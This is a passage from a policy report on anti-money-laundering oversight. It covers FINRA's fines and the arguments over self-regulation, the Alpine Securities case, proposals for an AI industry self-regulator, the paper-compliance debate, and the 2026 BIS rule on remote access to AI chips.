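In 2016 FINRA fined two Raymond James brokerages a total of $17 million because their AML procedures had failed for several years to detect, investigate and report suspicious activity. Their AML systems had not kept up with the rapid growth of the business. FINRA also fined one firm's former AML officer $25,000 and suspended her for three months. It had already sanctioned the other firm in 2012 for inadequate AML procedures, and that firm had agreed to review its program and certify that it was sound. The 2016 case suggests that FINRA had relied too heavily on that certification.

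Interactive Brokers, an online broker with many foreign customers, paid FINRA (2020) $15 million for anti-money-laundering failures that lasted more than five years. It had not properly monitored hundreds of millions of dollars in wire transfers, and it had too few people to investigate its alerts. The longest interval between FINRA examinations was four years at the time, so at least one routine examination should have taken place while the program was failing. The firm had to certify that it would carry out an outside consultant's recommendations. The SEC (2020) fined it another $11.5 million for failing to file suspicious activity reports on trades in very small companies, and the federal futures regulator, the CFTC (2020), collected more than $12 million.

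Robinhood, which runs a popular trading app, agreed in March 2025 to pay a $26 million fine and $3.75 million to customers. FINRA found that the company had missed suspicious trades, money transfers and account takeovers by hackers, and had opened thousands of accounts without properly verifying who the customers were. Weak identity checks were also part of a 2021 case in which FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million.

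So at least two of the three companies had a record with FINRA before the later fine, which suggests that a private examiner has the same trouble getting companies to make lasting fixes as the banking agencies do.

### The arguments over self-regulation

FINRA's resources are good evidence for industry funding. It has had about 720 examiners and managers for its few thousand firms, more than twice the staff of the IRS's whole BSA program, which had far more businesses to oversee. FINRA also doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. According to FINRA (2026), it earned so much in 2025 that it gave member firms $150 million in rebates.

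The same rebates illustrate the conflict of interest, because an examiner that returns money to the firms it examines has a reason to keep costs down. FINRA also credits "member feedback" for several of its recent changes to examinations. Its board has more governors from outside the industry than from within it, which limits the conflict but does not remove it.

Supporters of self-regulation also claim that it is faster and more expert. The 2002 rule is evidence of speed, especially since investment advisers still have no AML rule in force. But FINRA's predecessor had a deadline from Congress and a list of pillars to copy. The specialist teams are evidence of expertise, although an agency with the same money could organize its staff the same way.

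The evidence on leniency is mixed. FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Membership shrank much less over that decade. Total fines rose from $59 million to $75 million in 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Without one outsized fine, they would have fallen by 15%, according to PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025*. Better compliance could explain some of the two-thirds fall in cases, but probably not all of it.

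Each of the three AML fines described above was less than 1% of the parent company's annual revenue, which seems too little to change a large firm's budget. But in the Interactive Brokers case FINRA's fine was larger than the SEC's, so a government regulator would not necessarily have been harsher.

Executives at small firms, by contrast, have long said in private that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, and in 2025 it spent $27.7 million of them on better tools for examinations, investigations and other regulatory work. It could therefore have some incentive to impose more fines, and also an incentive to go easy on its largest members if it depends on them.

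Accountability is FINRA's weakest point. As a private company, it is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and voters can't remove its leaders. Some conservatives have called for abolishing FINRA, describing self-regulatory organizations as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

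Brokers have also challenged FINRA's powers in court, arguing that it is unconstitutional whether it is classified as part of the government or as a private body. If it is part of the government, the president must be able to appoint and remove its leaders, at least indirectly. If it is private, the private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving it government power unless an agency keeps the final say.

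Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, became the main test case. FINRA had moved to expel it for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees, and in 2023 tried to speed up the expulsion. Alpine sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court thought Alpine likely to succeed on this part of its nondelegation argument because an expelled firm could be out of business before the SEC looked at the case. The court did let FINRA's proceedings continue.

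One judge would have gone further, objecting in a partial dissent that the SEC doesn't control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

The case then returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell ruled against Alpine on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is private and "subordinate to the SEC", according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that she had no jurisdiction over Alpine's jury-trial claim, which belongs in a federal appeals court. Alpine said it would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

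The jury question may be a bigger threat to FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury if the agency seeks a fine. FINRA has no juries. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a firm owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

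For now, FINRA can examine and discipline brokers much as before, apart from the limit on immediate expulsion. Anyone who designs a new self-regulator should give a government agency the power to review its rules and stop severe penalties before they take effect.

### Proposals for an AI self-regulator

The idea of a "FINRA for AI" spread quickly in 2026. Lawfare, a website on national security law, traces it from an article it published in April to the White House in July. Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called in July for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan. In one version, the new regulator would have reported to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top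 AI Models* (2026).

The government plan then stalled. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The planned body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. Its first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, and some people in the industry fear the standards will become a barrier to new competitors.

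Supporters argue that AI changes too quickly for ordinary rulemaking and that the government lacks the expertise to assess it. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes the second point in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Another Lawfare article adds that AI safety is a collective action problem, because a company that spends more on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Rules that bind all members would help, but if membership were voluntary, they would not bind companies that stayed out.

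Critics of industry self-regulation for AI disagree about what should replace it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) would limit self-regulatory organizations to a narrow role alongside public regulators. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favors independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. The Cato Institute expects any private regulator to come gradually under federal control, as brokers' self-regulators did.

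### What a compute self-regulator would need

These proposals concern companies that develop AI models and don't address the checks that cloud providers make on customers. Congress could give a self-regulator for compute providers the two things it would need, compulsory membership and a government overseer. Membership would have to be compulsory because the provider most willing to rent to a front company is also the least likely to join voluntarily. The overseer would be needed to satisfy the courts and to act if the self-regulator protected its members.

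The compute industry couldn't supply enough members for a self-regulator like FINRA. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the world's cloud business. If members paid in proportion to revenue, these three would provide most of the self-regulator's budget. They would also employ many of the people qualified to be examiners, and those who became examiners might hope to return. FINRA has 3,184 members and can risk angering any one of them, but a compute self-regulator might hesitate to penalize a company that paid a quarter of its costs.

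Adding smaller providers and resellers would increase the number of members without changing who has most of the chips. With equal votes, a hundred small firms could write rules that burdened only the largest three. FINRA reserves board seats for small, medium and large firms, and a compute body could do the same while giving outsiders a majority. It could also set fees by law, so that no member could threaten to withhold them, and require examiners to report serious findings directly to the government.

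A self-regulator with few members can work. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear power companies set up an institute that inspects all their plants. A federal commission also has its own inspectors. The companies had a strong reason to police each other, since another accident anywhere could have closed every plant. Compute providers have less reason to, because if one rents chips to a forbidden customer, its competitors mainly lose a sale, unless the government responds with tighter rules for everyone.

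When there are only a few firms, a government agency can also more easily get the benefits of self-regulation without relying on an industry body. The OCC funds its examinations through fees on banks, and a compute agency could do the same and use the money to pay specialists. An industry body might still be useful for a narrower job that doesn't involve deciding whether to punish its biggest members, such as warning providers about a customer that another provider has rejected or that is splitting a large project among several of them.

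## Does paper compliance crowd out detection?

Bankers have long complained that examinations make them produce records instead of catching criminals. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest US banks, told Congress that demands for auditable results had created a "check-the-box, documentation-focused regime", according to Williams, in *Banks Criticize Slow Pace of AML Act Implementation*. Critics call the result paper compliance, meaning effort spent on records that satisfy an examiner and do little to detect crime. Their argument has five steps:

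1. Examiners see a bank's records, not its customers' crimes.
2. Regulators punish banks for missing reports but not for useless ones.
3. Banks therefore file too many reports and document too many decisions.
4. The weak reports hide the useful ones from investigators.
5. All this work takes time and money away from detecting crime.

The evidence is good for the early steps and gets thinner toward the end of the list.

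### What examiners see and what regulators punish

Examiners mostly see records, and both they and the banks seldom learn whether a reported customer was a criminal. In 2022 GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used reports, so FinCEN could not tell banks which ones had helped. As early as 1981, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* found that investigators made little use of the reports and that nobody knew how valuable they could be.

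The penalties for reporting errors are also uneven. A bank that reports an innocent customer has a safe harbor from lawsuits and pays no fine, while AmSouth Bank paid $50 million in 2004 for failing to file reports. But regulators rarely impose large penalties, and when they do, it is usually for a failed program rather than one missed report. Examiners criticize banks much more often. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that the banking agencies cited about 23% of their banks for BSA violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of the violations concerned the program as a whole.

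A compliance officer who wants a clean examination therefore has a reason to report doubtful cases, even if a fine is unlikely. Filing a report mainly to avoid blame for missing something is called defensive filing. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks increasingly saw defensive filing as the way to stay out of trouble.

### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) showed mathematically how high fines could make reports worthless. The model has a government, a bank and a single transaction, which is laundering with probability α. If the bank pays a monitoring cost *m*, it receives a high (suspicious) or low signal, which is correct with probability δ > ½. The bank can then file a report at cost *c*.

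The government sees only whether the bank filed a report. It chooses a probability *I* of discovering whether money was laundered, at a cost of *kI*². Laundering causes harm *h*, and prosecuting the launderer prevents a share ρ of it. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank *F*.

The probability of laundering after each signal follows from Bayes' rule:

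- after a high signal, β₁ = αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]
- after a low signal, β₀ = α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

Ideally, the bank monitors and reports only high signals. The government then investigates reported transactions with effort I₁ = β₁ρ*h*/2*k* and unreported ones with the much lower effort I₀ = β₀ρ*h*/2*k*. For the bank to behave this way, the fine must lie between two limits:

- It must be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile: *F* ≥ (*rc* + *m*) / (αδI₀), where *r* is the probability of a high signal.
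- It must be low enough that the bank stays silent after a low signal: *F* ≤ *c* / (β₀I₀).

If the fine is far too low, the bank doesn't monitor. If the fine is above an upper limit, the bank reports everything, so its reports don't help the government identify laundering. The government then prosecutes no more laundering than it would without any reports, and the bank has still paid for monitoring and filing.

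Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. If the government finds it worthwhile to uncover the truth about half of the reported transactions, the formulas imply that it does so for only 0.67% of the unreported ones. With a monitoring cost of $10 and a filing cost of $100, the fine should be between about $340,000 and $13 million. The government prosecutes 45% of laundering when the fine is in that range and 6% when it is higher.

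In Takáts's model, more harmful laundering calls for a lower fine, because the government investigates more and the bank is more likely to get caught. Very cheap reporting is a problem, because a fine large enough to make the bank monitor may then make it report everything. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report and returning the money to the industry as a whole.

Takáts's evidence for the model is suggestive. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Yet money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The model predicts this pattern, but the data cover less than a decade, and prosecutors could have had other reasons to bring fewer cases.

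### A simpler version, and FinCEN's 2025 guidance

A bank files a report when *p* × *F* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance that not filing will lead to the penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *c* is the cost of filing. With a $10 million penalty and a $1,000 filing cost, the bank files when *p* is above 1 in 10,000. If it expected every missed case to be discovered, it would report a customer who was 99.99% likely to be innocent, but if it expected only one missed case in 100 to be discovered, it would wait until the chance of guilt reached 1 in 100. Banks' beliefs about the chance of discovery therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

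Not filing also has a cost. If an analyst has to spend $600 worth of time explaining a decision not to file, filing costs only $400 more, and the threshold for filing drops to 1 in 25,000.

FinCEN's October 2025 guidance that banks need not document such decisions could reduce that cost. Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley had acknowledged complaints that the documentation was increasingly onerous, according to LexBlog. Under the guidance, as published by NCUA (2025), a bank that has already reported a customer also need not carry out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued. If it chooses to file follow-up reports, the first is due 150 days after it detected the original activity, allowing 30 days for the original report, 90 days of further activity and 30 days to file again.

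FinCEN (2025) said the aim of the guidance was to "de-prioritize low-value activity", but FINRA points out that the guidance doesn't change any legal requirements. The penalty for a missed report hasn't changed, so a cautious bank may keep documenting its decisions in case an examiner asks.

### Why most alerts are false anyway

Even a bank that never worried about examiners would investigate mostly innocent people, because launderers are rare. If 100 of a bank's million accounts belong to launderers, and its software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, the bank gets 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 points to a launderer.

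Better detection barely changes this ratio. If the software caught all 100 launderers, the bank would have only ten more true alerts. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, because about one alert in 12 would then be true.

Real banks face similar odds. GAO describes a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine SARs. That bank dismissed nearly all of its false alarms, which is the opposite of defensive filing. A filing is defensive only if the analyst would have closed the case had nobody been checking. A low share of useful reports can't show how often that happens, because most honest suspicions about rare crimes are also wrong.

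### How much banks file and what it costs

Banks and other institutions filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, up 8% from 2024. Banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million of those. Defensive filing could explain some of the growth, but so could more fraud or more electronic payments.

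Much low-value reporting is compulsory. Institutions had no discretion over most of the 21.5 million currency transaction reports they filed in fiscal year 2025, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports. The $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) estimates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in each year since 2014.

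Some SARs are nearly automatic too. FinCEN has expected banks to file one on any marijuana business, even where state law allows it, because of the federal ban. About 80% of these reports involve nothing suspicious beyond the marijuana itself, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Changing the rules would reduce reports like these, but lowering fines wouldn't.

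The most widely cited cost figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute. The 19 banks that took part employed more than 14,000 people on BSA compliance and spent about $2.4 billion. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. The banks supplied the data, fund the institute as members and want lighter rules. The figures may still be right, but nobody else can check them.

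GAO is a more neutral source, though its estimates cover only 11 banks. Compliance cost these banks between $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and 0.6% at the three largest. The cost per SAR ranged from about $300 to nearly $18,000. The cheapest SARs mostly concerned structuring, and these cases took less than two hours each to investigate and report. The most expensive were two reports on suspected fraud against older customers, which took about 80 hours each.

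Estimates of how long a SAR takes depend heavily on which work they include. The Bank Policy Institute calculated an average of 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Consumer Finance Monitor explains that FinCEN left out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. FinCEN's estimate is about 9% of the institute's, which roughly matches GAO's finding that only about 7% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting went on completing and filing the reports.

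### Do weak reports bury the useful ones?

The 2018 survey found that, among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. The Bank Policy Institute later described this as 4% of all 640,000 reports, which is different because some banks didn't keep track and a median ignores how many reports each bank filed. The figure also misses any investigator who reads a report without contacting the bank. FinCEN told GAO that law enforcement agencies had looked at at least 60% of all SARs by December 2019, and the FBI runs every report through its own software. A report can be read without being useful, but 4% clearly understates how many are used.

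Investigators value the reports. GAO surveyed 5,257 staff at six federal agencies, and about 57% replied. An estimated 72% of those who conducted investigations had used BSA reports in them. At least 74% of users had no alternative source or only a less efficient one, such as a subpoena, which can take weeks or months. In FinCEN's survey, 91% of users considered the data valuable, but FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

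Whether many weak reports do harm depends on how investigators use them. In Takáts's model, the government learns only that a report exists, so each extra report makes the others less informative. A real SAR contains names, account numbers and a narrative that investigators can search. A detective searching for a suspect's name will find the right report almost as easily among five million as among 500,000. Weak reports are a bigger problem for the teams of investigators who meet, typically monthly, to read their district's new SARs and look for cases nobody has opened.

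IRS criminal investigators mostly use BSA reports in investigations that began some other way. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal year 2025 had a BSA report on the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. The 88.6% figure overstates the reports' value, because a restaurant owner under investigation for tax fraud may have dozens of routine currency reports that didn't help investigators. The 11.7% figure is better evidence of their value, and nearly nine in ten of those investigations began with a SAR.

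Defenders of the system also argue that a report may prove useful years later. GAO tested this for currency reports. Law enforcement had opened 5.7% of them in FinCEN's database within three years of filing, 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different filing years, but it suggests that a fairly small share of reports are first opened years later. These figures may overstate use, because users can download 5,000 reports at a time and may not use them all, or understate it, because investigators can see some of a report's contents in the search results without opening it.

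Old reports can also be useful in bulk, because together they can show patterns that no single report would reveal. In August 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 linked to suspected human smuggling. It found that such reports fell by 62% in 2025 and that money services businesses had filed about 97% of them.

### What happens after inspections

The best direct evidence on whether examiners cause useless reporting comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to compare how reporting changed at banks after an on-site inspection with how it changed at other banks over the same period. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then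 took action against them. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory suggests.

The Italian result is a serious problem for the claim that inspections mainly produce paper. It doesn't refute Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive, because Italian banks may have been below that point. American fines are among the world's largest, so the result may not apply to US banks. There appears to be no comparable US study.

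It is harder to establish whether enforcement reduces laundering, because deterred crimes leave no record. The 30% fall in transfers to Colombia after the Treasury's 1996 order is a rare visible effect. Law enforcement officials also told GAO that criminals try hard to avoid currency reports and often expose themselves in the process. From 2019 to 2023, institutions reported more than 900,000 instances a year of structuring, which means arranging transactions to avoid these reports. By this reasoning, currency reports may be useful even if nobody reads them.

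But international rules meant to curb laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold in others, according to research co-authored by the economist Alessandro Peri (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026).

### Accounts that banks refuse or close

A bank can also avoid blame by dropping the customer, a practice often called de-risking. If an account earns $300 a year and costs $500 to monitor, the bank has a reason to close it even if it suspects nothing.

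Ten of the 11 banks in GAO's study, all but the largest, held down their compliance costs by avoiding certain higher-risk products, customers or locations. Five did not offer online banking or online account opening, partly for this reason. One credit union kept money services businesses as customers but charged them a monthly fee toward the cost of monitoring. It filed 17,691 currency reports in 2018, more than any other bank in the study except the two largest. In about 13% of the marijuana reports, the bank recorded that it had ended the relationship.

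These figures show that compliance costs affect whom banks serve, but not how many accounts banks close or whether examiners' pressure caused the closures. Closures can leave honest customers, such as shopkeepers, without a bank account for no benefit. They can also hurt detection, because investigators can no longer watch the account of a launderer who has moved elsewhere.

### How much criminal money the system stops

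*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the harshest estimate of the system's results, concluding that it affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. The calculation, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), divides the about $3 billion that authorities intercept each year by an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds. Pol puts compliance costs at more than $300 billion, over a hundred times the amount recovered.

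Both sides of that comparison are uncertain. Pol writes that the data are poorly validated and that the findings "cannot be definitive". Other estimates of the share intercepted are higher, though still very low. The United Nations put it at 0.2% in 2011, according to interest.co.nz, and an American Banker article arguing the finance industry's case for reform puts it at "as little as 1%", ten times Pol's figure. Cost estimates often come from banks, their trade groups and compliance software companies, all of which benefit if the costs look large.

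A more basic objection is that seizing money is only one purpose of the system. Reports also help to convict people, recover taxes and deter some crimes. In the earlier *Uncomfortable truths*, Pol calls the seizure rate an "interim proxy" and agrees that the real test is whether crime falls. When Pol made similar criticisms in New Zealand, Suzanne Snively of Transparency International replied that it was unrealistic to expect tougher rules to stop criminals outright (RNZ, 2018). That is fair, but it doesn't answer Pol's finding that countries that extended the rules to lawyers and accountants, such as Britain, intercepted no more than countries that hadn't, such as Australia.

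Estimates of total laundering don't settle the question either. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review by an International Monetary Fund (IMF) lawyer, cites a range of 2 to 5% of world GDP and concludes that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering. The head of the IMF gave the same range in 1998, but it is so wide that laundering could have halved as a share of GDP since then and still be within it.

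### Would less paperwork mean more detection?

The volume of reports and the cost of compliance are well documented. The claim that paperwork crowds out detection is an inference from them, and the Treasury's case for its 2026 proposals partly depends on it. To test the claim, somebody would have to check whether banks catch more launderers when they do less paperwork.

The existing cost figures don't clearly show that paper compliance crowds out detection. In GAO's study, monitoring and investigating alerts made up about 83% of the cost of suspicious activity reporting. Most of these alerts were harmless, but a bank has to check them to find the few that matter. Staff presumably spent some of that time documenting why alerts were harmless, but GAO's figures don't show how much.

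The crowding-out argument also assumes that a bank with less paperwork would spend the savings on better detection, when it might just keep the money. TD Bank's case shows that a bank can have good paperwork and terrible detection. But TD Bank was also holding its compliance budget flat, so fewer forms might only have made its program cheaper.

Regulators could fairly test whether paperwork crowds out detection by exempting a randomly chosen group of banks from some documentation, then running seeded tests on those banks and a comparison group. If the exempted banks caught more of the test cases, the critics would be right. If they caught the same number at lower cost, the paperwork would be wasteful but would not be crowding out detection. US agencies could have tried this when they loosened their documentation rules in October 2025, but they loosened them for every bank at once, leaving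 no comparison group.

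## What compute providers must now check about their customers

Until November 2026, a data center in Malaysia could rent American AI chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a US license to buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, said in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

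The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, gives data centers abroad a duty similar to a bank's duty to know its customers. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce cited a 2018 export-control law as its authority to skip the usual advance notice.

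The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule instead of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. The Treasury also oversees FinCEN, but BIS's summary of the rule mentions neither the AML programs nor the examinations that banks face.

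### Who needs a license

The rule applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, from the United States, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to a company from a country of concern. These countries are Macau and the more than 20 places under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides on applications case by case.

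The duty can also arise after the sale. Suppose a data center company in Portugal buys 4,000 chips to rent to European customers, and a year later rents 1,500 of them to the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese software company. The data center company now needs a license because the chips' use has changed, even though they haven't moved. The seller does not need one unless it knew about the plan.

The rule also covers indirect access. If the Portuguese company rents to a reseller and knows that the reseller's customer is Chinese, the rule applies as if the company had rented to that customer directly. This is stricter than the rule for banks, which are not responsible for a money transmitter's customers.

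BIS also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are, because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

The rule appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country all involve chips abroad. A provider could probably still rent chips in Virginia to a Chinese company without a license under this rule.

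### Headquarters and parent companies

A customer falls under the rule if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a country of concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used this test for chip sales since November 2023. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the test covers subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

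A provider therefore has to trace a corporate customer's owners up to the top company and find out where it is headquartered, whereas a bank looks for the individuals who are the customer's beneficial owners. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a company that really operates from Singapore, a bank would record the owner's name, but the company would probably pass the provider's headquarters test because it has no Chinese parent company.

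BIS also expects providers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in countries of concern. The Singapore company's provider should therefore find out who owns the company, even if no license is required. It is less clear what the provider should do next. Ownership might be a warning sign that the company's real headquarters is outside Singapore, for example if its managers all work in Shenzhen.

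A front company is harder to detect. In the shell-company experiments described earlier, many firms were willing to set up a company without properly identifying the customer. A provider that reads only a front company's registration papers may never learn of the Chinese company behind it.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power that US export controls use. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It would therefore take roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold.

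The table repeats the calculation for other chips, using the manufacturers' published speeds without the shortcuts they sometimes include in headline figures.

| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 335 |

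Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are several times faster than the B200, so one or two racks of 72 would be enough.

At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s would cost about $13 million a year. A customer spending that much would be large for a compute provider but small for an AI developer. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. At that rate, training a model like GPT-4, which required an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would take about two years.

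BIS's threshold is therefore much lower than the one Egan and Heim suggested. It is also based on how much computing power a customer can use at once, whereas theirs would have counted the customer's total operations over time. A customer who rented 700 H100s for three years would stay below BIS's threshold but eventually cross theirs.

BIS has allowed larger amounts in other rules. Its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan that it never enforced and has now rescinded, included an exception for small shipments. Exporters could have sent a single buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025), or about 1,700 H100s. But that limit applied to chip sales rather than rentals, which the new limit covers.

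The rule partly covers customers who split up their orders. A provider must add together the computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a customer rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the provider must count 800. But if the customer rents 400 from each of two unrelated providers, neither rental exceeds the threshold, and each provider may be unaware of the other rental. Banks have the same problem when a customer splits cash deposits among several of them.

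It is less clear whether a provider must add up the computing power of different customers. BIS's summary refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Five unrelated Chinese customers with 200 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power. It also advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve customers from countries of concern separate from their other chips.

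### What the provider has to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. If the Portuguese company's new customer pays from a Shanghai bank account and its engineers log in from Beijing, the company can't safely rely on a form that gives a Paris address.

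Under BIS's older guidance, an exporter who sees no warning signs need not investigate whether a customer is telling the truth, unless a regulation expressly requires more. The November rule is stricter. BIS states that it requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. The FFIEC manual spends many pages on what examiners will look for at a bank, but BIS's summary doesn't specify how many layers of ownership a provider must check or how often it must check again.

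An exemption for "commercial recommender systems" makes the provider's job harder. These systems choose which products or videos to show people, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on what the customer runs, which a provider often can't see. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word, look for patterns in how the chips are used, or get permission to inspect the work.

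Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 3,000 H100s through its Singapore subsidiary for product recommendations. If it later uses 1,000 of them to train a chatbot, it exceeds the threshold, but the bill from its provider would look the same.

### Services that were already running

Some data centers were already providing this much computing power to companies from countries of concern when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must get a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they will "face future export restrictions". A data center that needs new chips every year or two might fear losing access to them more than paying a fine.

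Morrison Foerster thinks several of BIS's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements are significant but open to challenge. The data centers had BIS's 2009 and 2014 positions to rely on, and they may object to being penalized for a service that was lawful when it started.

The rule may already have affected the market. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or canceled since the rule came out. That suggests companies are taking the rule seriously, but it doesn't show how much of that business was the kind the rule was meant to stop. Some companies may just be waiting for licenses. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep using data centers abroad to run finished models.

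### The 2024 proposal and the bills in Congress

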